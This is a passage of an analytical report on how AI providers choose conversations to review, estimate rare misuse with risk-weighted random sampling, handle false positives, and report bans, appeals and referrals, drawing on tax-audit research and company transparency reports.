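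A company can sue misusers who have no account of their own to ban. Microsoft has sued members of a group it calls Storm-2139, accusing them of using stolen customer credentials to access its AI services and reselling that access. In February 2025 it publicly named several of them. According to Microsoft, the case led some members to blame one another, which suggests that exposure worried them more than losing access would have.

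Suing a reseller may also do more good than suing its customers, because it can make replacement accounts scarcer for all of them. But the effect could be brief. Booter services recovered within weeks of several police takedowns, and new resellers could open just as quickly. Lawsuits are also too slow and expensive for ordinary breaches, and a defendant in another country may ignore the court.

A police investigation is the heaviest sanction a provider can trigger. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's ban closed one of the user's accounts but did not affect a second one. A referral to the police would have been about the person, however many accounts they had. Nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the attack, but they could have done things that OpenAI could not, such as visiting the user at home.

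Such a referral is useful mainly for stopping the person referred. The threat of one might deter a fraudster who weighs risks against profits, but someone planning a mass killing may already have accepted far worse consequences. The threat could also discourage people from telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, when a sympathetic answer might have led them to seek help.

Looser criteria for referral catch more dangerous people but also produce more false alarms. If one in 1,000 users whose conversations met the criteria would commit violence, the police would investigate 999 others for each attacker. An unnecessary visit from the police can be much worse than a wrongful ban, and the provider cannot undo it on appeal. Human review therefore matters even more before a referral than before a ban.

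Referral also depends on the police being willing and able to act. That is a reasonable assumption for a fraudster in the same country as the victims, but less so for the scam centres that OpenAI traced to Cambodia and Myanmar. It fails when the misuser works for the state. The ChatGPT user who wanted help against Japan's prime minister had links to Chinese law enforcement, so the local police were unlikely to investigate.

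## Choosing what to review: risk scores or random samples

Every sanction, from a warning to a police referral, depends on somebody finding the breach, and reviewers can look at only a small fraction of what people do with a model. They will catch the most misusers by checking the most suspicious cases. But if they check only those, the provider can't tell how much misuse it is missing, because nobody has looked at the rest. To find out, it has to have reviewers also check some cases picked at random, nearly all of which will turn out to be innocent.

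### How tax offices do both

Most IRS audits are risk-based, meaning the agency picks returns that a score or a tip marks as suspicious. It also audits some returns at random and uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to train DIF, its secret selection formula.

Random audits are easy to cut when money is short. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the IRS's random sample shrank from 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 14,000 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. Only 1,500 of those 4,000 represented all taxpayers, because the IRS focused the other 2,500 on taxpayers likely to owe a lot. IRS officials expect the smaller sample to make their estimates less certain.

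In Norway, random audits came before the risk score. *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits* (Løyland, Raaum and colleagues, 2019) describes how the tax administration singled out about 310,000 people with large deductions and audited a random 15,000 of them in 2013. Officials corrected the returns of 20.4% of the audited people in the study, compared with only 5.6% of those left to the routine checks, in which a computer flags odd-looking returns.

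The routine checks therefore found about 27% of the people whom a full audit would have corrected. They found about 45% of the money, because they tended to catch the larger errors. The tax office could calculate the 27% detection rate only because it had audited people who did not look suspicious.

The administration then used the audit results to train a model that gives each taxpayer a risk score between 0 and 1, based on about 50 characteristics. In the random audits, officials had corrected the returns of about 5% of people with scores below 0.25 and more than 40% of those with scores above 0.75. This comparison may overstate the model's accuracy because the model was trained on the same audits. But in the Norwegian experiment that Kotsadam and colleagues studied, officials corrected the returns of 65% of the taxpayers whom a risk model had rated highest, which suggests that such scores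 also work on new returns.

For 2014, the administration audited all 6,500 people whose scores passed a cutoff. Løyland and colleagues compared people just above the cutoff with people just below it. The two groups were otherwise much alike, and neither could have known where the cutoff was. Over the next three years, the people just above it claimed about 21,000 kroner less than those just below. The random audits had produced a similar drop among people with high scores, of nearly 18,000 kroner over four years.

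The random audits covered the whole range of scores, so unlike the comparison at the cutoff, they could help in deciding whether to audit someone with a score of 0.3. Their results suggested that an audit would bring in more than its cost of about 1,330 kroner for anyone with a score above roughly 0.2, while the administration was auditing only people above 0.75. (This counts the effect on public revenue and ignores the trouble an audit causes the taxpayer.) The administration could not have discovered that its cutoff was too high if it had audited only the people with the highest scores.

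### One set of audits for both purposes

When a tax office audits someone at random, it gives up the money it could have recovered by auditing a suspect. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS on Adaptive Bin Sampling, a method that uses the same audits to recover revenue and make a population estimate.

A model predicts how much tax an audit of each return would recover. The office can guarantee audits for a few returns with the highest predictions. It turns the remaining predictions into weights, with a setting that controls how strongly they favour risky returns, and groups returns with similar weights. For each remaining audit, it draws a group at random, with better odds for riskier groups, and then picks a return at random from that group.

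Each return therefore has a known chance of selection, which the office can use to correct its estimates for the oversampling of risky returns. A return with a 1 in 5 chance counts as five returns, so $1,000 of unpaid tax on it adds $5,000 to the estimated total. A return with a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100. When the audits are finished, the office retrains the model on the results and repeats the process.

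Henderson and colleagues tested the method on random IRS audits from 2006 to 2014, treating those returns as the whole population. Each year a selection method could pick 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and it received the audit results after a one-year delay. They repeated the test 20 times on different subsets of the returns.

| Selection method | Unpaid tax found | Average error in the estimate of total unpaid tax | Spread of the estimate between runs | Audits that found less than $200 |
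|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

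All the methods that used predictions found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random selection, and the differences among those methods were too small to be reliable. They differed much more in how well they estimated total unpaid tax. Auditing only the highest predictions gave an estimate that was consistently off. Adaptive Bin Sampling was right on average, but its estimate in any one run could easily be wrong by a quarter.

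In a single year, auditing only the highest predictions would usually give an estimate closer to the truth, even though it is consistently wrong. Averaging over several years favors Adaptive Bin Sampling because its chance errors partly cancel out. Over four independent years, the spread of its steadier version would fall from 24.5% to about 12%, while the consistent error from auditing only the highest predictions would stay at 16%.

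On these figures, the third method, which mixes the highest predictions with some random audits and uses the model to estimate the total, has the smallest total error. Henderson and colleagues reject it for many public agencies because its estimates aren't guaranteed to be unbiased. An AI provider doesn't have to meet a US agency's standards, but it also has reason to be cautious, because its estimate would depend on a model of last year's misuse, and misusers change their methods much faster than taxpayers do.

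### Looking for one conversation in 10,000

Random tax audits recover part of their cost because tax errors are common. HMRC found underpaid tax in 36% of its random audits. But if one conversation in 10,000 breaks an AI provider's rules, a reviewer who reads 100,000 random conversations will find only about ten breaches. Ten breaches would also give only a rough estimate of the breach rate, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 per 100,000.

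The number of conversations needed for an estimate of a given precision is about

n = (1.96 ÷ m)² × (1 − θ) ÷ θ

where θ is the prevalence (the share of all use that breaks the rules), m is the acceptable margin of error as a fraction of θ, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. For a margin of 20%, n is about 960,000 conversations, of which only 96 would be breaches. At a minute each, they would take 16,000 hours to read.

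A small random sample can rule out a very common problem, but not a rare one. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes an audit of Ash, an AI service for mental health, in which clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations, whether or not the service's safety systems had flagged them. If a review like this finds no missed cases, the true rate is probably below 3 divided by the number of conversations reviewed, which is 0.5% for 600. That could reassure a provider worried about a problem in one conversation in 20, but the 0.5% limit is 50 times higher than a rate of one in 10,000. The audit also left out users who did not agree to share their data.

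Risk scores can greatly reduce the amount of review needed. Suppose a provider has 100 million conversations, 10,000 of which breach its policies, and the 1% with the highest scores contain 80% of those breaches. If reviewers read 46,000 of the million high-scoring conversations and 228,000 of the other 99 million, they would expect to find about 368 breaches in the first group and five in the second.

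Each high-scoring conversation in the sample represents about 22 conversations, and each of the others represents about 434, so the estimated total is 368 × 22 + 5 × 434, or a little over 10,000 breaches. Without this weighting, the provider would wrongly conclude that 14 conversations in 10,000 are breaches. The weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 960,000 random conversations, although reviewers read only 274,000.

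The saving depends on how many breaches the score misses.

| Share of breaches in the highest-scoring 1% | Conversations to read for a 20% margin |
|---|---|
| No score available | 960,000 |
| 50% | 576,000 |
| 80% | 274,000 |
| 95% | 98,000 |

In the 80% example, reviewers do most of their reading to find breaches that the score missed. A provider that skipped the low-scoring conversations would save most of the work but would be assuming that the score had missed none.

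Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has used this kind of sampling every day for more than a year. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain that an item's chance of selection rises with its risk score and its number of views. A small minimum weight gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance. For three policies, adding the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, and Pinterest can now detect weekly changes of about 5 to 6.5% in their prevalence.

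Favouring risky items too strongly can make an estimate less precise. In a simulation, weighting items by their scores narrowed the margin of error by 46%, but a far steeper weighting made the margin almost three times as wide as it was under the moderate one, because a few heavily weighted items dominated the result. With much less accurate scores, the estimate stayed correct and only its margin of error grew. This is useful for an AI provider whose classifiers gradually become less accurate as misusers change their methods.

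### What automated review changes

At Pinterest, a language model now labels the sample by applying the written policy to each item, and human experts check a random selection of its decisions. Dobi and colleagues report that this is about 15 times faster than human review alone and costs less than a tenth as much. An AI provider could have a model read all 960,000 conversations, but would then have to deal with the model's mistakes.

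If the model recognises a share r of breaches (its recall) and wrongly marks a share f of lawful conversations (its false-positive rate), the prevalence it measures is

measured prevalence = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the model would flag 86 real breaches and 960 conversations that broke no rules, so the measured prevalence would be 11 times the true one. Missing a tenth of the breaches distorts the estimate far less, so Pinterest concentrates on reducing false positives.

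A provider that knows both error rates can correct the result with a formula that medical researchers use for screening tests:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f)

When misuse is rare, however, the correction is very sensitive to errors in f. If the provider believes f is 0.10% when it is really 0.11%, the corrected estimate is more than double the true value.

Having people read everything the model marks would be safer. They would read about 1,050 conversations instead of 960,000 and remove most of the false positives. They would still have to search some unmarked conversations for breaches the model missed, again concentrating on those with higher scores.

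*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) recommends testing classifiers on made-up conversations and real ones from outside sources, so that staff do not routinely read users' chats. But it cautions that a classifier's probabilities may not stay accurate in real use. A provider that never looks at its users' conversations therefore cannot be sure how much misuse its classifier is finding.

Privacy is a stronger objection to random review than to reviewing flagged conversations, because almost every conversation in a random sample comes from someone who has done nothing wrong. Tax offices check honest people too. Most of the Norwegians whose returns passed the random audit never learned about it, and an AI user whose conversation was reviewed would probably never find out either.

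Providers can reduce the intrusion by studying summaries of groups of conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic tool that does this, and notes that the company does not automatically punish accounts for falling into a suspicious group, since the group may include lawful users. Summaries can still leak identifying details. *CanaryBench* (2026), which tests for such leaks, recommends a minimum group size, set at 25 conversations in its own experiments.

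Minimum group sizes make rare misuse harder to measure. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic analysed samples of about 250,000 conversations each for researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. If one conversation in 10,000 were a breach, each sample would contain about 25 breaches, enough to estimate the breach rate to within roughly 39%. If those 25 were divided among fraud, hacking and other kinds of misuse, every group would fall below the minimum. The pilot also excluded Anthropic's business and API customers, so it could not have measured misuse among them.

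Outsiders currently have little information even about dangers that attract much attention. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) looked for the number of conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users who had sought support. It identified a handful of deaths and injuries from news reports but found no public source with complete figures for the conversations.

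### Flagging more lawful users than misusers

The rarity of misuse complicates enforcement as well as measurement. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, 0.1% of which belong to misusers, and a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Lawful users | 99,900,000 | 99,900 | 99,800,100 |

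The detector correctly clears 99.9% of lawful users, yet more than half of the accounts it flags belong to lawful users. If only one account in 10,000 belonged to a misuser, that share would rise to about 92%. A provider that banned every flagged account would ban mostly lawful users.

The number of lawful users flagged also depends on whether the 0.1% applies to each account or each conversation. If it applied to each conversation, and mistakes were independent, a lawful user with 100 conversations would have a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag. If every lawful user had 100 conversations, about 9.5 million of them would be flagged at least once.

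Human review can fix much of this, but it takes a lot of time. If reviewers confirmed 95% of the flagged misusers and mistakenly confirmed 2% of the flagged lawful users, the provider would ban 85,500 misusers and about 2,000 lawful users. At ten minutes per account, the reviews would take nearly 32,000 hours, about a year's work for 16 people. Automated checks could do some of this work, but only if they made different mistakes from the first detector. A second classifier that also treated every discussion of malware as an attack would confirm the first one's errors.

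A provider can estimate the share of its flags that are wrong to within about three percentage points by thoroughly reviewing 1,000 of them chosen at random. Estimating how many misusers the detector missed is far harder. The 10,000 it missed make up about one in 10,000 of the 99.8 million unflagged accounts, so an estimate within 20% would again take a random sample of around 960,000 accounts, unless a different score could narrow the search. Providers therefore have a strong practical reason to measure their false positives much more closely than the misuse they miss.

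### Who gets picked

Errors and reviews can also fall unevenly on different groups, even if the selection formula does not use group membership. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The agency does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and checked their method against records of self-reported race.

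The gap was largest among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for lower-paid workers. To find out why, the researchers simulated other ways of choosing the same number of credit claimants to audit. They used the random audits to learn what audits would have found on returns the IRS had not selected.

| How the returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
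|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The racial gap in audit selection reverses when the target is all unpaid tax rather than wrongly claimed credits. Credit errors often concern which children a person may claim, and such errors were more common among Black claimants. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came mainly from people who hid business income, and these people were disproportionately not Black. The IRS's actual selection closely resembled the simulation that targeted overclaimed credits.

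Cost helps explain the appeal of that target. Elzayn and colleagues put the average cost of an audit at $23 for a credit claimant without substantial business income and $370 for one with it. Looking for simple errors let the IRS check many more people for the same money, but this approach found less unpaid tax. The researchers could not publish the real selection formula, so their explanation depends on how well the simulations match it, but the gap in audit rates does not.

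An AI provider makes the same kind of choice when it decides what its risk score should predict. A score that predicts whether a reviewer will confirm a breach favours breaches that are quick to prove, such as an explicit request for something forbidden. A score that predicts harm would send reviewers to fewer, harder cases, such as fraud spread over hundreds of ordinary-looking messages. The first score could lead to more bans, but mainly of careless or inexperienced users.

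Providers often do not know their users' race, but they usually know what language users write in and what type of account they have. Reviewers could group accounts by language or type, take random samples of flagged and unflagged accounts from each group, and compare both the false positives and the missed breaches. Comparing ban rates alone would not be enough, since one group might break the rules more often. The samples would have to be large for the smaller groups, but the IRS's redesigned random sample includes fewer than 500 earned income tax credit claims a year, down from more than 2,500.

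### Learning only from past catches

Training a risk score on the misusers a provider has already caught would avoid the expense of random review, but the score would reflect what the provider is good at finding. Suppose 500 people use a model for phishing and 500 for romance scams, and the provider has caught 400 of the phishers but only 20 of the romance scammers. Phishers then make up 95% of the misusers in its records. If the provider treats everyone it has not caught as lawful, it will also train the score on 480 romance scammers as examples of good behaviour.

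Reviewers who follow the score will then find even fewer romance scams, which will seem to confirm that such scams are rare. The IRS avoids this by training DIF only on random audits, because its other audits cover people it already suspected and look only at the parts of the return that seemed wrong.

The test by Henderson and colleagues suggests that choosing cases only by risk score need not reduce catches. Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions found as much money as any other method, apparently because the model's mistakes led it to select a wide variety of returns. Adding non-random audits to the training data also improved predictions. But the model started with two years of random audits, and the test used old records, so taxpayers could not react to it. Misusers who discover what a risk model misses have good reason to keep doing it.

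Reviewers can fail to recognise breaches even in a random sample. The IRS estimates that its thorough random audits miss nearly half of what individuals underreport. It compares examiners who audit similar items, estimates how much more the best would have found, and raises its figure to match. According to GAO, this increased the estimate for 2014–2016 from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. If no examiner can spot a scheme, the adjusted estimate will leave it out too. An AI provider could give the same random conversations to several reviewers and compare their results, but they may all miss a purchase order meant to evade sanctions.

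Anthropic's work on cyberattacks illustrates how hard it is to generalise from the accounts a company catches. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six.

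These accounts are not a random sample of attackers, or even of banned attackers. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes them as "just a subset" of the accounts the company banned, chosen because it had enough detail about them. For comparison, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts of all kinds in the first half of 2026. Attackers who did more probably left more detail, so the selection may favour busy attackers over people who tried something once and stopped.

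The rise in risk could therefore come from a change in detection. For example, there might be 2,000 low-risk attackers and 1,000 higher-risk ones in each half of the year. If Anthropic caught 10% of both groups in the first half, 33% of its catches would be higher-risk. If it then caught 25% of the higher-risk group and still 10% of the low-risk group, that share would rise to 56% even though the attackers had not changed.

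Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also note that more attackers were asking for help inside networks they had already entered, but this pattern comes from the same selected accounts. Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to look for the behaviour of the highest-risk attackers. This is sensible enforcement, but it will probably raise the share of such attackers among those caught next year, whatever happens to their actual number.

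Selection also affects other findings. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Attackers may prefer it, or it may leave clearer evidence than a chat does. The accounts prove that people use Claude to develop malware (560 accounts) and to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network (54 accounts). But they can't be used to estimate what share of Claude's users do either, or how many attackers Anthropic failed to notice.

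When Pinterest updates the risk score that guides its sampling, it runs the old and new versions side by side and checks that both lead to the same estimate of prevalence. This keeps it from mistaking a change in the score for a change in prevalence. Anthropic could similarly take weighted random samples of accounts from both halves of the year and have the same reviewers apply one fixed procedure to all of them. If the share of higher-risk attackers still rose, better detection could not explain the increase.

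## What an enforcement report should disclose

Every six months, Anthropic reports how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many bans it reversed. These figures are much simpler than a weighted random sample.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
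| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Between late 2025 and early 2026, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals almost 25-fold. About one appeal in ten succeeded in early 2026, up from one in 30. These ratios are approximate, since some appeals probably concerned bans from the previous period.

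### What ban totals leave out

Ban totals alone can't show whether enforcement deters misuse. Bans rise when people break more rules, but also when a company gets better at catching them or gains more users. So neither the fall in early 2025 nor the jump in 2026 shows whether deterrence works. Anthropic does not say how many active accounts it has, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the share it bans has changed.

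The grounds for a ban have also widened. Anthropic mentioned only violations of its usage policy when it started the series and in its August 2025 update. In January 2026, it added violations of its terms of service and of its rules about which regions it serves. The consumer terms require users to be at least 18, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, so the total could now include 16-year-olds who use Claude for homework as well as extortion gangs.

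The new wording came one period before the jump, so it alone does not explain the jump. Anthropic may have started to enforce the added rules more strictly, or it may have faced more mass sign-ups. A single reseller in the distillation case ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, so 11.4 million accounts could belong to far fewer people.

The number of reversed bans is a poor guide to the number of mistaken ones because about 96% of bans lead to no appeal. Fraudsters with spare accounts have little reason to appeal, but some lawful users don't appeal either. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in early 2026, or 0.4% of the total. If every wrongly banned user had appealed and won, the number of mistakes would also be 42,000. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, it would be about 1.2 million. The true number could be anywhere in that range, or outside it if reviewers often decide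 appeals wrongly.

### What other companies publish

OpenAI's statistics page, *Trust & transparency*, has no total for bans or appeals. For the first half of 2026, it lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and 794 government requests for user data. Of those requests, 146 were for content that users had written or uploaded, and 28 were emergency requests.

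OpenAI made 947 child-safety reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the same period a year later, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. But OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or image, so the totals don't measure the number of offenders. Google publishes a total without saying how many of the reports involve AI.

Anthropic sent far fewer, 15,079 in the first half of 2026, but it explains more about them. It found 12,614 by matching files against known illegal material and 2,018 with a classifier that looks for new material. Another 193 concerned offences such as grooming. With this breakdown, readers can see that the new classifier accounts for a small part of the increase since early 2025, when Anthropic relied on matching alone and reported only 613 items. Readers can't trace changes in the number of bans to detection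 methods in this way.

Other companies disclose less. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, reviewed 13 providers in 2026, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek (Smith, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026). Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* rates the leading companies' progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate and the other companies' progress as limited. Partnership on AI concludes that nobody outside the companies knows how common any kind of misuse is, apart from what the companies report about child abuse material.

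### What European law adds

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires more detail. Companies must fill in a standard template that breaks down their actions by type of violation, how they detected it and what they did about it. They must also report user complaints.

The template was designed for social media, and AI companies have trouble using it. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, and the company says the format "is not always suitable" for the service. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT and several other services for users in the EU, but does not list the API that developers use.

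Small choices of method can also mislead readers. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, so a reader could easily think it had locked out people it had only warned. If it removes an item and closes the account, it counts two actions. It calculates the typical response time for a broad category as the median of the subcategory medians, regardless of how many cases each subcategory contains. If 990 cases in one subcategory took an hour each and ten in another took 101 hours each, the reported figure would be 51 hours, although 99% of the cases took one hour.

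Even so, a standard format can reveal information that companies would not have volunteered. In the first round of reports under the Act, X reported that it had more than 2,000 moderators whose main language was English but no more than two for Polish or Dutch. An AI provider that reported its reviewers by language would show users where its enforcement is weak, but people seeking to misuse its models would learn this too.

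Other rules call for less disclosure. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) compared six government policies, as of February 2024, with a list of 100 things developers could disclose. The policies covered ten on average. The EU's AI Act covered the most, 30, but only eight of those concerned how people use a model after its release. Partnership on AI finds that newer laws and voluntary commitments increasingly have companies disclose information privately. A voluntary scheme described in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes a question about which practices companies use to identify misuse. In its answer, OpenAI mentions monitoring, enforcement and transparency reports.

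### What researchers asked for

In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called for AI transparency reports. They wanted companies to define each kind of harmful output, explain how they detect it and report how often it occurs. They also wanted an analysis of how well each company's safety filters and enforcement work.

They argued that this would be affordable because a company needs to analyse only a small sample of conversations. That is true for common problems, such as wrong medical advice, which they also wanted companies to count. But measuring rare misuse can take hundreds of thousands of conversations.

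Bommasani and colleagues developed the idea further, based on the strengths and failings of social media reports. They proposed that an outside party decide what goes into the report, that every company use the same format, and that each figure come with its method and enough context to interpret it. A company that withholds a figure should leave the field in place and explain why. On enforcement, they wanted companies to estimate the total number of violations from random samples and compare it with the number they had detected.

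*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers and found that all of them meet the easiest request, which is to disclose the uses they permit and prohibit. Only three published evidence on how well the safety measures trained into their models worked. None gave detailed usage figures for its main model, which are needed to turn a count of violations into a rate.

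The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of that fall may be due to a harder test, because only nine of the old criteria stayed the same and several others became stricter. But voluntary cooperation clearly declined, with fourteen companies submitting reports for the 2024 edition and only seven for 2025.

Anthropic was the only developer to get full marks from Stanford CRFM for its usage policy and enforcement. It earned the point for enforcement statistics by publishing its total bans, appeals and reversals, although the centre's own example of a good answer was a quarterly report that counts violations for each prohibited use. A company can therefore get full marks without publishing what either group of researchers asked for.

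### When disclosure changes nothing

Better reports may not lead to better enforcement. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws that make developers describe their training data, and identifies three common failures. The required information may not serve the law's purpose, may never be checked for accuracy, and may not change what anyone does. All three problems could easily affect enforcement reports too.

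The main comparison is with food labels. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random products and found that the labels on 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped this random testing. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA won only two court orders over misleading labels.

Companies can also respond to a disclosure rule in ways that defeat its purpose. After US law required food labels to mention sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because declaring too much was less risky than declaring too little. If the public judged an AI company by its ban total, the company could raise that number by closing masses of dormant or duplicate accounts. If the public judged it by reversals, it could reject more appeals.

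Few users will read even a good enforcement report. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can explain them to others.

### Eight possible disclosures

A disclosure can discourage misuse, help misusers avoid detection, or help outsiders judge the provider. Nobody has tested most of these effects for AI, so the ratings in the table are judgements based on evidence from taxes, games and cybercrime.

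| Disclosure | Deterrent value | Help to evaders | Use to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, from random samples | Depends on what users believed before | Little, unless it reveals the detection rate | High |
| Bans by reason | Some | Little, if categories are broad | High |
| Time to detection | Some, if it is short | Some | Moderate |
| Returns after bans | None, or negative | Some | High |
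| Reversals and wrongful bans | Some, if mistakes are rare | Almost none | High |
| Referrals to the authorities | Some | Almost none | Moderate |
| Monitor recall | Depends on what users believed before | High, if broken down by type of misuse | Moderate |
| Detailed methods | Little | High | Moderate |

An enforcement report should disclose the prevalence of misuse, a figure that a company cannot improve by banning more accounts unless the bans reduce misuse. The report should separate forbidden requests that the model refused from those it answered, since the answered ones cause most of the harm.

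If a provider publishes both the prevalence of breaches and the number it detected, readers can work out its detection rate. Bommasani and colleagues wanted providers to publish both numbers. This would be very useful for holding a provider to account, but it could weaken deterrence. A provider could instead publish the prevalence and give the number of detected breaches only to an auditor.

A report should break down **bans by reason**, which would make the existing totals much easier to interpret. If 11 million of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans were for fake sign-ups and unsupported regions (an invented split), the other 400,000 would be fewer than its total for early 2025. The breakdown would also make the figures more relevant to people tempted by the same kinds of misuse. A fraudster learns little from a total of 11.4 million, but may worry about a large number of bans for fraud. Very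 narrow categories could show which kinds of misuse a provider rarely catches, so the provider should combine the smallest categories.

**Time to detection.** Misusers who see that detection is fast know that they will not profit from an account for long. But exact figures help organised groups plan when to replace their accounts, so broad bands such as "within a day" are safer.

Outsiders could misread this figure, because a provider can measure it only for the misusers it catches. Suppose a provider catches 100 misusers in one year, each after one day. The next year it catches another 100 just as quickly, plus 120 who had each operated for 90 days. Its median time to detection rises from one day to 90, although its enforcement has improved. The number of forbidden answers that people got before the provider stopped them would be a better measure of harm, but it has the same bias.

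**Returns after bans.** A report should disclose what share of banned users return, because outsiders cannot otherwise judge whether bans keep people away. Publishing a high rate would advertise that returning is easy, while a low rate might only mean that the provider fails to recognise people who come back. Until a provider has a sound estimate, it could report roughly how many separate people or groups were behind the accounts it banned, so that readers can distinguish a million individual misusers from 50 resellers with 20,000 accounts each.

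An enforcement report should disclose how many bans the provider reversed and estimate how many were wrongful. People have more reason to follow the rules when those who follow them are rarely banned, and misusers learn almost nothing from a published error rate. Rather than rely on appeals, the provider could have a separate team review about 1,000 randomly chosen bans, including uncontested ones. It should report the results by reason for the ban, since a rule about fake accounts and a rule about weapons research are likely to produce very different mistakes.

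**Referrals.** OpenAI's 794 government requests count only the times authorities approached the company. Its users have good reason to ask, after Tumbler Ridge, how often it goes to the police on its own initiative. Members of cybercrime forums already believe that AI companies cooperate with the police, and a published number might make that fear more concrete. To avoid frightening people who only want to talk about violent or suicidal thoughts, a provider could explain its criteria for referral and report how many conversations reviewers examined but did not refer. It should group the cases broadly enough that nobody can identify an individual.

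A provider that wants to keep some of its monitors' recall scores secret should decide which categories it will publish before it sees the results, and should say that it did so. Otherwise, readers will assume that it left out the bad scores. If a provider reports 95% recall for biological weapons and nothing for romance scams, for example, they will assume that recall for romance scams is low.

A provider can describe its enforcement methods without revealing the signals that trigger a flag. Wan and colleagues make a similar distinction for measures that prevent model theft. Eight of the 13 developers in their study describe those measures in general terms, and the researchers think this weakens security little or not at all.

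Companies can still exchange the sensitive details. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Experiments that would measure deterrence

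None of these eight figures measures how many people a provider deters. Even a fall in prevalence could come from better filters or from a change in who uses the model. To isolate deterrence, a provider has to randomly assign similar users to different treatment and compare what they do. One experiment could test several explanations at once.

| Group | What users see | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
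| A | Nothing | A baseline |
| B | A polite reminder of a rule | Whether a reminder is enough |
| C | The reminder, and a statement that the provider looks for breaches and closes accounts | Whether the threat of punishment adds anything |
| D | The same as group C, and the true odds of detection | Whether the number matters |

Group B, which receives a reminder without a threat, is essential. The Twitter experiment had no such group, so it could not separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the reminder.

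Counting automated flags could greatly exaggerate the effect. Suppose that group A commits 1,000 breaches and the detector flags 60% of them, or 600. Group C commits 950, but its members have become more careful, so the detector flags only 40%, or 380. Group C then has 37% fewer flags than group A but only 5% fewer breaches. Blind human review of random samples from every group would avoid this error, and weighting the samples by risk score would reduce the work.

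Such an experiment needs a great deal of reading. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from a breach rate of p₁ to one of p₂, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

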